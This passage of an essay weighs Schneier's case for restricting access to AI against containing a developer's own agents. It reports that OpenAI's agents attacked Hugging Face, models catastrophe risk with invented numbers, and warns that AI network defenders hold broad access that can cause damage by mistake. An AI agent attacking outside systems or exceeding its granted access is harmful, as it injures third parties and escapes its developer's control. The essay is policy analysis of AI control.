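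Schneier also says that restrictions hurt the victim. Hugging Face could not get OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to help analyse the attack, because both companies limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. It used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. Critics reply that both companies had programmes for vetted defenders, and that Hugging Face knew this but chose not to apply. They add that the attackers used kinds of weakness Hugging Face already knew it had. If so, fixing those weaknesses beforehand would have helped more than better models.

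Most of the controls on Schneier's list restrict who can obtain or use a capability, and none is a sandbox around a developer's own agents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, not criminals with a copy of the model. A sandbox that held would have protected Hugging Face no matter how many people could download Kimi K3.

One of Schneier's own arguments makes containment more attractive. He compares AI to a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner didn't want, and says this will always be possible because people never specify their goals completely. If no instruction can cover every case, limits that don't depend on the instruction become more useful.

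One careful developer can reduce the total risk only slightly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers have equally dangerous systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that containment cuts each system's chance to 0.2%. If one developer contains its system, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.6% to 8.8%. If all ten do, it falls to 2%. The smaller reduction is still worthwhile, especially for the people whom that developer's agents might otherwise have attacked, but most of the benefit requires the other developers to contain their systems too.

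Schneier's position is strongest for abilities that several developers already have and that defenders can counter, such as finding common software flaws. One company's restrictions on its customers delay misuse of these abilities by a few months at most. His position is much weaker for accidents at a developer and for a model well ahead of the rest.

Better defence would also reduce the damage from uncontained agents, since they would have fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. But an AI that defends a company's network needs extensive access to it, often including permission to change settings and shut down machines. If thousands of companies adopt such defenders, they will protect themselves against outside attackers by giving more agents enough access to do serious damage by mistake. Each company would still have to decide which systems its defender may change without approval.
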